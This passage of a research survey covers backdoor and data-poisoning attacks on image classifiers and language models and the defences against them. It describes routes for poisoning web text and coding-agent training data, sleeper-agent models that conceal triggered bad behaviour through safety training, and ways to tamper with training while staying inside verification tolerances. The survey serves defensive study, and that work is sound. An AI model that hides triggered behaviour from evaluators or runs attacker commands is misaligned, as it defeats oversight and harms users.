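Removing images and retraining is wasteful if the training run itself can separate poisoned images from clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) noticed that networks usually learn poisoned images first. A trigger that always appears with one label is much easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. They trained on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each at a poison rate of 10%. In every case, average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images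 was close to zero after two passes through the data.

Simply discarding the images with low loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and a few dozen of them can be enough for a strong attack. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap during the first 20 of 100 passes by replacing the ordinary loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5.

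Training lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above 0.5. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images tend to stay near the threshold, but the poisoned ones are so easy to learn that many fall well below it. After the 20th pass through the data, the method isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

During the remaining passes, the network minimises

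average loss on the other 99% − average loss on the isolated 1%.

The minus sign means that training now makes the network worse at predicting the isolated images' labels. Many poisoned images remain in the other 99%, but they depend on the same link between trigger and class, so breaking that link for the few isolated ones also weakens it for the rest.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% and slightly raised clean accuracy. On unpoisoned data, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Even when half the dataset was poisoned, it reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. At a poison rate of 70%, the method failed, with blended triggers still working 62% of the time and generated sample-specific triggers 69%. Blended triggers also survived better than most in the main tests, working 16.2% of the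 time on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on a dataset of German traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that these triggers are harder to isolate because they blend into the background and look like natural artifacts, which clean images can also contain.

Anti-backdoor learning assumes that the network learns the poison unusually early and that the dataset contains much more poison than the filter isolates. Narcissus undermines both assumptions. The filter isolates one per cent of the training data, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10, but Narcissus poisons only 25. Even if the filter caught all of them, the network would also unlearn at least 475 clean images. The trigger also resembles natural features of its class, so the poisoned images are less likely to stand out early in training. Zeng and colleagues report that anti-backdoor learning does not robustly stop Narcissus. Gaps like this are easy to overlook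 because, as Abad and colleagues found, researchers rarely test defences on clean-label attacks.

### Meta-Sift

Many other defences start from a small set of images that the defender trusts. If all the data come from the web, the defender may have no such set, and a random sample may include poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that normally caught 99.95% of BadNets images using 100 trusted images, but caught only 3.11% when a single poisoned image got into the trusted set. In another test, a repaired network still had an attack success rate of 82% when eight of the 1,000 trusted images were poisoned, compared with 13% when the set was clean.

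Meta-Sift looks for a small clean subset and makes no attempt to find all the poison. It relies on the idea that a network trained only on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones, because they carry an unfamiliar trigger, a wrong label or both. So if D is the dataset, the method looks for a part B such that

a network trained on B has the highest possible loss on the rest of D.

Trying every split would take far too long. Meta-Sift instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, where a high weight means "probably clean", and trains two networks together. The classifier learns mostly from images with high weights. A much smaller network sets the weights from each image's loss, and training adjusts it so that images with low weights have as high a loss as possible. After one ordinary warm-up pass, the classifier takes a trial step for each batch of images, the weighting network adjusts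 to the result, and the classifier then takes its real step with the new weights.

Meta-Sift trains several such pairs from different random starting points. Each pair then assigns weights to randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, because predictions on clean images tend to stay the same after such changes. Meta-Sift averages the weights and keeps the highest-ranked images in each class.

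Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to pick 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10 in each of 12 attack settings, including label-flipping attacks that have no trigger. None of the images it picked were poisoned. Five older methods of ranking suspicious images rarely avoided every poisoned image, and some did worse than random selection. When Zeng and colleagues gave a backdoor-removal method a random sample of poisoned traffic-sign data, the attack still succeeded 96.6% of the time. With a subset picked by Meta-Sift, the rate fell to 10.7%.

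Meta-Sift can reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model, so the rest of the data still needs another defence. It does worst on attacks that leave labels unchanged, such as Narcissus. On traffic signs, it separated BadNets images almost perfectly, but with Narcissus its precision held only up to about 2,000 images.

Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own method, Meta-Sift, by disguising poisoned images in two ways, but the 1,000 images it chose were still clean. Their 12 settings didn't include Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, so it is unclear how well it would work against those. Meta-Sift also assumes that poisoned images are a minority in every class. Zeng and colleagues consider an attack that poisons the majority less practical. That is reasonable for bird photographs from thousands of sources, but less so for a face-recognition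 dataset where each class is one person, who supplies the photos and could poison most of them.

### Planting a harmless trigger

A defender who controls training can also add a backdoor on purpose. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, mention "controlled poisoning" among the defences that act during training. In one version, the defender adds a known trigger to some training images and changes their labels by a fixed rule, such as moving each to the next class in a list. The network learns this harmless backdoor along with any hidden one. When the model is in use, the defender adds the known trigger to every incoming image and reverses the rule on the network's output. If "cat" follows "bird" in the list, the network outputs "cat" for an image of a bird, and the defender changes it back to "bird".

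This approach doesn't require the defender to find any poisoned images, but it assumes that the defender's trigger overrides the attacker's when an image contains both. That is plausible if the attacker's trigger is a small patch that the network has learned as a separate shortcut. Narcissus should be harder to override, because the defender's rule still depends on the network recognising what the image shows. If the attacker's trigger makes a truck look like a bird to the network, the network will output "cat", and reversing the rule will give "bird", the label the attacker wanted.

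## Checking text data for language models

The filters for image data score every example in a dataset of 50,000. A language model may train on hundreds of billions of tokens, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison pretraining data, from which a language model learns to predict the next token. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations, and in preference training, it learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. Reinforcement learning gives the model tasks and rewards successful attempts.

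Post-training data are usually private, but outsiders can still affect them. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. Developers also increasingly train cheaper models on recordings of a strong model carrying out tasks on live websites, so whoever controls one of those sites can influence the training examples.

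### From a web page to the training set

In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders could tamper with well-known datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads later, so an attacker could buy a lapsed address and put new material there. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that up to 6.5% of its tokens were open to manipulation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) estimated that this would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

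Most pretraining text comes from less prominent pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison could get in through public comment sections. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed as

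0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The three factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of the resulting pages that pass the filters.

This is close to the one-in-a-thousand pass rate that Banerjee and Aarne assumed for a good poison filter, but most of the loss here is unrelated to detecting poison. An attacker can see which pages have comments and skip the rest. About 4% of posted comments would reach the training set. The filters treated planted comments much like real ones, passing 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with the original comments.

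The real share could be lower, because the estimate doesn't account for moderators or protections against bots, and AI companies may filter differently. Graf and colleagues also ruled out online adverts as a route, because their content doesn't appear in the page text that Common Crawl saves.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran every combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce random text.

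They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is

exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

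The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, more than the 287,000 in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation. They made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of documents worked about equally well. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the backdoor. Manoj and Blum's theorem implies the same for simpler classifiers.

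The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted the curve

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The poison rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, but the attacker needs only about three more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same runs, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow with dataset size.

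Gibberish is a crude target behaviour that users would notice. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous one, running a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean post-training (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning) to make each model an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer.

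They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text that could appear in the user's own request. The table gives average results after all post-training for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
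|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if the harmful command appears in any of 32 tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair, but the single-try figure of 50.9% is the right one to compare with attack success rates from other studies.

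The rare string worked repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. If its 1.8% success rate had applied equally to every prompt, 32 tries would have produced at least one success on around 40% of prompts, instead of the 10.5% observed. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it on only a few prompts could easily miss the backdoor.

Benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general tests, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on clean data. None of the post-trained models produced the harmful command on the standard set of ordinary requests. Testing for the backdoor right after pretraining would have understated how well it later worked. The ordinary trigger then worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the largest models, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. This average rose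 to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands.

The 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that produced gibberish in the other study. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the harmful command did not appear after post-training in any of five runs. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. So 250 documents were enough to produce a simple behaviour measured before any post-training, but that number is not a general threshold for backdooring a language model.

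The studies' results also seem to conflict on model size, which made almost no difference to the gibberish backdoor but a large difference to the agent one. This may be partly because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smaller models got much more training relative to their size (about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest).

In some additional runs, Hu and colleagues increased the amount of training text along with the model's size, as Souly and colleagues had done. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, so these results neither confirm nor refute the trend. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable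 as their largest model. They may be right, but that model has only 4 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A developer who can't find the poisoned data can sometimes remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data during training. In the fine-tuning experiment, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor almost to zero. Souly and colleagues didn't test further clean training on the gibberish models.

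Training directly against the target behaviour worked faster. When the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers, the German backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. But they knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One model wrote secure code in normal use but inserted security flaws when the prompt indicated a certain year. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for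 prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model not to respond that way.

The backdoors survived all three treatments. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. The bad behaviour then disappeared from tests, but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it. Souly and colleagues note that backdoors lasted better in larger models, and that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three treatments, especially on smaller models.

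Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so their experiment couldn't show whether poisoned web pages from an outsider would produce an equally durable backdoor. The agent experiment partly addresses this question, since its poisoned data appeared only in pretraining and clean post-training barely weakened the backdoor.

Other pretraining poison was less durable. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to make models favour one company over a competitor. This is a bias rather than a backdoor, because it needs no hidden trigger. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the preference shifted by about 19 percentage points in both a 65-million-parameter model and a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one. The larger model kept less of the effect, the opposite of what happened with the agents. The target behaviours and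 post-training differed too much to say why, but a developer can't assume that either pattern will hold for an unknown backdoor.

### Poison in post-training data

Attackers can change a model's behavior with a small number of post-training examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues used as few as 100 to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Rando and Tramèr showed the same year that an attacker could also plant a backdoor through the ratings used in preference training.

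Researchers have recently turned to coding agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they run commands. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause such agents to run an attacker's code. Minnich and two co-authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned checkpoints.

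Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 clean recordings of coding tasks plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. They tested the backdoors on software projects that the models had not seen in training.

| Poisoned recordings, relative to clean ones | Attack success rate on unseen projects |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 32.7% to 63.4% |
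| 50% | 84.1% to 94.8% |

The results up to 10% cover one target behaviour, while the other results cover three. At the lower rates, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks similar to those in training, so testing on those tasks would have overstated the danger from a small amount of poison.

The training mixture also contained clean examples, so the highest setting corresponds to a poison rate of 25% as usually defined. At that rate, someone who read 20 random examples would have a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one. But the victim in this scenario never sees the data, because the attacker trains the model and publishes only the finished checkpoint. The victim has to examine the weights or scan the model for triggers instead.

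Later reinforcement learning on clean tasks left the backdoor intact. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% over 12 training steps in the smaller model, and it went from 84.1% to 83.8% over 22 steps in the larger one. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcing good behaviour through training is not an effective defence. Their runs were short, though, so they don't show what a developer's full post-training would do.

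The extra training did help hide the attack. Planting the backdoor had reduced the smaller model's score on a test of terminal tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6%, so a user comparing scores would have had a reason to choose the backdoored model.

### Reading a sample

The simplest check on a dataset is to read some of it. Suppose that 250 documents in a pretraining set of 260 million are poisoned. The total is an assumption, based on 260 billion tokens and an average of 1,000 tokens per document. If someone reads 100,000 documents at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is

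1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.096) ≈ 9%.

Reading 100,000 documents at a minute each would take one person almost 1,700 hours. To have a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned document, the reader would need to check about 3.1 million, which is roughly 26 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the poison, and the human inspectors who checked CIFAR-10 missed most of the subtly altered images.

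Sampling is far more likely to detect the amount of poison used in the agent experiment. If documents again average 1,000 tokens, 500,000 poisoned ones would make up about 0.5% of the collection, and reading 1,000 at random would give a 99% chance of finding one. An attacker who needs more poison to plant a complex behaviour is therefore more likely to be discovered. Even in the run with 2,500 poisoned documents, reading 100,000 at random would give a 92% chance of finding one.

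Filters designed for images don't solve the problem when only 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned. Anti-backdoor learning doesn't reliably stop an attack with 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. In this text dataset, it would isolate 2.6 million documents, more than 99.99% of which would be clean.

### Filters, duplicates and provenance records

A filter can check every document, and in pretraining many false alarms are acceptable. If the filter wrongly discards 0.1% of the clean text, the developer loses 260,000 documents out of 260 million, which hardly matters. Missing poisoned documents matters much more, because a few hundred can be enough to implant a backdoor. In the gibberish backdoor experiment, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded. If an attacker planted 1,000, a filter would have to catch about 90% of them to leave only 100, the number that failed.

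Souly et al. and Hu et al. put their poison directly into the training data, so their experiments don't show what a filter would have caught. Gibberish should be among the easier kinds of poison to remove. Graf et al. tested using a language model to rewrite web text before training, and found that this removed the signal from gibberish-style poison. About two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived, because a faithful rewrite preserves a text's meaning.

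Poison made of ordinary text is even harder for a content filter to detect. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an attack of this kind that needs as few as 90 examples. It recommends, among other things, testing whether a model behaves consistently on inputs of different lengths. Length can itself be a trigger, as in MetaBackdoor, an attack that Syros and colleagues discuss. Searching the data for a suspicious phrase would not detect that attack.

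A trigger may also be absent from the data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training text. As with the hidden-trigger attacks on images, a developer who knew the trigger could search the whole dataset and not find it.

Removing duplicates is standard practice in preparing web text, and it should help against an attacker who publishes the same page thousands of times. But it had no effect on the planted comments, because the software compared whole documents and each copy of a comment was in a different document. Comparing shorter passages might catch the repetition, but it might also remove quotations and standard notices.

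Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or filtering them separately from the main text. Removal would prevent attacks through comments if the software reliably identified them, but the developer would also lose useful discussions. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page saved at different times and treating newly added user content as higher risk.

If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the person compiling it can publish a provenance record with a hash of each file. Anyone who downloads the files later can then detect the substitution that Carlini and colleagues described, but not poison that was there from the start.

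Records can also help developers decide which text to trust. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring known sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, while Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages that accept comments without a login. Neither group tested whether its proposal stops an attack. The records would need to identify who contributed each part of a page, because a record with only the web address would attribute a stranger's comment to the site's owner.

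Tracing data to its source is much more practical for post-training data than for pretraining data, because post-training data comes from fewer suppliers. If each supplier signs every batch it delivers, a developer who finds one poisoned example can trace it to its supplier, set aside that supplier's other batches and identify every model trained on them.

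## Checking the training run

A developer can train on a clean dataset and still get a backdoored model. The weights W = A(D, r) depend on the training program A and the random choices r as well as the data D, so an attacker who controls the program or the random choices can insert a backdoor without changing the stored data.

### Backdoors from clean data

Most training code comes from open-source libraries that few developers read. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) showed that changing the code that computes the loss is enough to plant a backdoor. During training, the altered code makes triggered copies of the examples in memory, gives them false labels and adds their loss to the ordinary loss. Training then minimises the same two-part sum as in BadNets, but the poisoned examples are never saved to disk. The attack is "blind" because the attacker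 sees neither the training data nor the finished model. It worked on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with a single pixel as the trigger.

Flareon, which Qin and colleagues published in 2022, modifies the augmentation code instead. Augmentation randomly crops, flips or distorts images before each pass through the data so that the network sees more variety. Flareon adds a subtle warp that serves as the trigger. It doesn't change the labels or the loss, so someone who reviewed only the loss code would miss it.

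The developer could detect either attack by comparing a hash of all the code that ran, including libraries, with the hash of a reviewed version. Repeating the training is not enough, because a verifier who installs the same tampered library will reproduce the backdoor and get matching results.

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by choosing the order of the training examples. Each training step changes the weights according to the average effect of a batch of examples, so the attacker groups ordinary, correctly labelled examples into batches whose average effect resembles that of poisoned ones. To expose this, the developer needs to declare a random seed in advance and log the batches, so that a verifier can regenerate the order from the seed and compare it with the log. Someone other than the trainer should pick the seed, since a trainer could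 try many and keep one that produces an order that suits the attack.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own private data, and a server averages their updates. The server never sees the data, so it can't filter out poisoned examples. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, first released in 2018 by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, showed that one malicious participant, selected for a single round, could give the shared model a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. The attacker enlarged the malicious update so that averaging would not dilute it. A signed record of each participant's update would show where the unusual one came from, but many federated systems deliberately avoid keeping such a record because individual updates can leak private data. Backdoor attacks on federated learning are now a research field with their own benchmark, BackFed.

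The architecture can contain a backdoor too. Bober-Irizar and colleagues described in 2022 how to design a network with a path that reacts to a trigger whatever the weights are, so retraining from scratch doesn't remove the backdoor. The BadNets user, who fixed the architecture in advance, would be safe from this attack. Other users need a record of the architecture that someone has read line by line, and a check that the deployed model matches it.

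A compiler, which translates a finished model into instructions for a particular chip, can add a backdoor after training. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this with *ImpNet*, also from 2022. The data, training log and signed weights are still genuine after such an attack. A developer could expose the change by compiling the model again with a trusted copy of the compiler and comparing the hashes of the two compiled programs.

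### Proof-of-learning

Code hashes and seeds record only what the trainer claims to have run, so someone still has to check that the run took place. The verifier can't just train the model again and compare the results, because two honest runs from different starting weights end with different final weights. Short stretches of a run are much more repeatable. Jia and colleagues used this in 2021 to design proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier recomputes some of the steps between them.

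Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a recent version:

1. The trainer divides the run into short segments. For each one, the trainer saves the weights and the state of the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) at the start, the list of examples in each batch, and the weights at the end.
2. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a hash of these records and can no longer change them unnoticed.
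3. The verifier picks segments using random numbers that did not exist when the trainer published the hash.
4. For each segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps on the declared data and measures the distance between the result and the saved end weights.
5. The verifier rejects the run if the distance exceeds a tolerance, which comes from repeating segments of an honest run.

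If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of a training run is fabricated, checking 30 randomly chosen segments gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false segment. This works well against a trainer who skips work to save money, since saving much money means faking much of the run. A backdoor may need far fewer altered steps. If only one of a run's 10,000 segments is false, 30 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 9,500 checks.

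Nguyen and colleagues also tried a check that takes less compute, using only statistics of the gradients, the quantities that determine each weight change. It caught strong tampering but could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Only recomputation exposed those fabrications. The networks in the experiment had at most 500,000 weights, so the results provide little evidence of how much compute these checks would take for a language model.

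Nguyen and colleagues cite two later studies in which an attacker produced proof-of-learning logs that passed the original check with less work than honest training takes. This is harder when the trainer publishes the records before the verifier chooses segments. Another weakness is that the check measures the distance between two sets of weights. According to *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), it is ineffective against small changes to the weights, which backdoors typically cause.

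Saving every checkpoint of a large model takes too much storage, so the system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) computes a short fingerprint of the weights at every update, along with hashes of the optimiser state and the data. Each signed record depends on the one before it, which prevents a trainer from removing or replacing an update without detection. The system replays a random 1% of updates in full. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this made training take up to 1.19 times as long.

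Replaying 1% of a run's updates gives a 99.3% chance of catching a trainer who altered 500 updates, but only a 9.6% chance if the trainer altered ten. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for the amounts of poisoned data that earlier studies found effective, when the altered data is spread evenly over the run. The guarantee therefore depends on the minimum number of updates an attacker needs to alter, which nobody has established for backdoors in general.

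### Rounding errors and tolerance

A verifier who repeats an honest step exactly as declared may still get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. Different chips also split the sums differently. Each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the differences can grow.

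The verifier needs a tolerance for differences between honest runs, so a pass proves only that the trainer's weights are close to the honest result. Anyone who knows the tolerance can try to tamper within it. Longer gaps between checkpoints save storage, but they let honest runs drift further apart, so the tolerance has to grow.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a dishonest trainer who wanted to change a model's answers on chosen inputs and altered the training only as much as each check allowed. When the check limited the total distance between weights, as proof-of-learning does, more of these manipulations succeeded the further apart the checkpoints were. Ordinary tests would not have caught them. In a separate experiment with no check on the training, the manipulation succeeded on all ten targets, while the image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

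Su and colleagues' own method compares gradients instead of weights, and it uses the full distribution of differences because an average could mask a large change to a few weights. None of the targeted manipulations succeeded within its limits, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. When five verifiers each rechecked 5% of a run, total computation rose by 14.3%. The results are encouraging, but the manipulations changed answers on particular inputs and did not plant a trigger. The method also doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, and it assumes that someone honest set the limits.

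The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable, so that the tolerance can be zero. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing a fixed order of operations slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%, which is a small slowdown for removing the tolerance. Exact repeatability is harder for the largest models, which developers often split so that several GPUs share the work of a single layer. For large transfers between those GPUs, the available repeatable settings reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

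### Proof-of-training-data

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a check that avoids most of the recomputation. The trainer hands over the dataset, the order of the examples and a series of checkpoints. A language model briefly memorises the examples it has just been trained on, so its loss on them is lower than on similar text it hasn't seen. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this dip in loss on the examples that the trainer claims to have just used.

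If the trainer left out some of the declared data, the expected dip will be missing. But if the trainer added secret data, the model will still have memorised the declared examples, so the test can pass. This gap is serious for backdoors because poisoning usually adds data. Liu and Sharma found that the method did not reliably detect added data. In Su and colleagues' tests on a language model, a simplified version did nothing to limit the manipulations.

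### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik and colleagues designed Proof-of-Training-Steps, published in October 2025, specifically for backdoors in language models. The auditor checks individual steps during training, so the developer can stop a bad run early.

The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights. The trainer performs one step and hands over the new weights with a full recipe, including the batch of examples, the settings and the random seeds. The auditor then freezes the early layers and repeats the step only for the last ones, beginning with the layer that turns the model's internal representation into a score for each possible token. The auditor accepts the step if

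‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε,

where the left side is the straight-line distance between the two versions of those last layers, and ε comes from the distances seen in repeated honest runs.

The auditor can save time by freezing the early layers. This doesn't affect the comparison for a single step, because the first update to the last layers depends only on the starting weights and the batch. By the second step, the trainer's early layers no longer match the auditor's frozen ones. Detection got worse when Seddik and colleagues checked up to four steps at once, so the auditor has to check one step at a time.

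The tests used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned part of it so that the model would refuse legitimate requests or answer harmful ones when a trigger was present. For most of the models, the last layer alone showed a marked difference when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only at 50%, although including a few more layers helped. Checking a step was up to three times faster than training it. Secret extra training steps were even easier to notice because they moved the weights further.

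Users would easily notice the backdoors in these experiments. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the models refused between 14.5% and 46.4% of ordinary requests that had no trigger. Pretraining poison can also be far more dilute than 10% of a batch. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor. Seddik and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they report their main results as ratios of distances, so it is hard to tell how often an auditor would miss an attack or reject an honest step.

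The method also requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware. It is poorly suited to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, because LoRA usually doesn't change the layers the auditor inspects.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Most of the checks so far require the verifier to see the weights and at least some of the data. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing protocols prove a model came from a committed dataset and a random seed through the declared training process, and reveal nothing else about the data or the model.

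The trainer first publishes commitments, short codes that fix the data and the starting weights without revealing them. The training step is then written as a very large set of equations. A matrix multiplication becomes multiplications and additions, and functions that are hard to express this way become lookups in a table of permitted input-output pairs. The trainer then proves that the committed values and all the intermediate results satisfy the equations. The verifier sends random challenges that a false set of values would almost certainly fail.

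Such a proof is fast to check but slow to produce, because it has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for a single LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover has to allocate about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, one layer at a time. It puts the proving time for one step at 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

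*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step and a final proof that takes less than a fifth of a second to check on a laptop. Xia and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't give the size of the model, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The field has still advanced a lot since *zkDL* (2023), which described its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Nobody has yet produced a proof of the full pretraining of a large language model.

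The proof also covers different arithmetic from what the GPU did, because these proof systems use exact whole numbers and the trainer has to convert the model's rounded decimals first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this conversion is acceptable for proving a model's answers but not its training, where the aim is to prove which operations took place. They propose a system, not yet built, that would handle the GPU's own arithmetic and check random samples of the run. They project that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away and list thirteen open problems.

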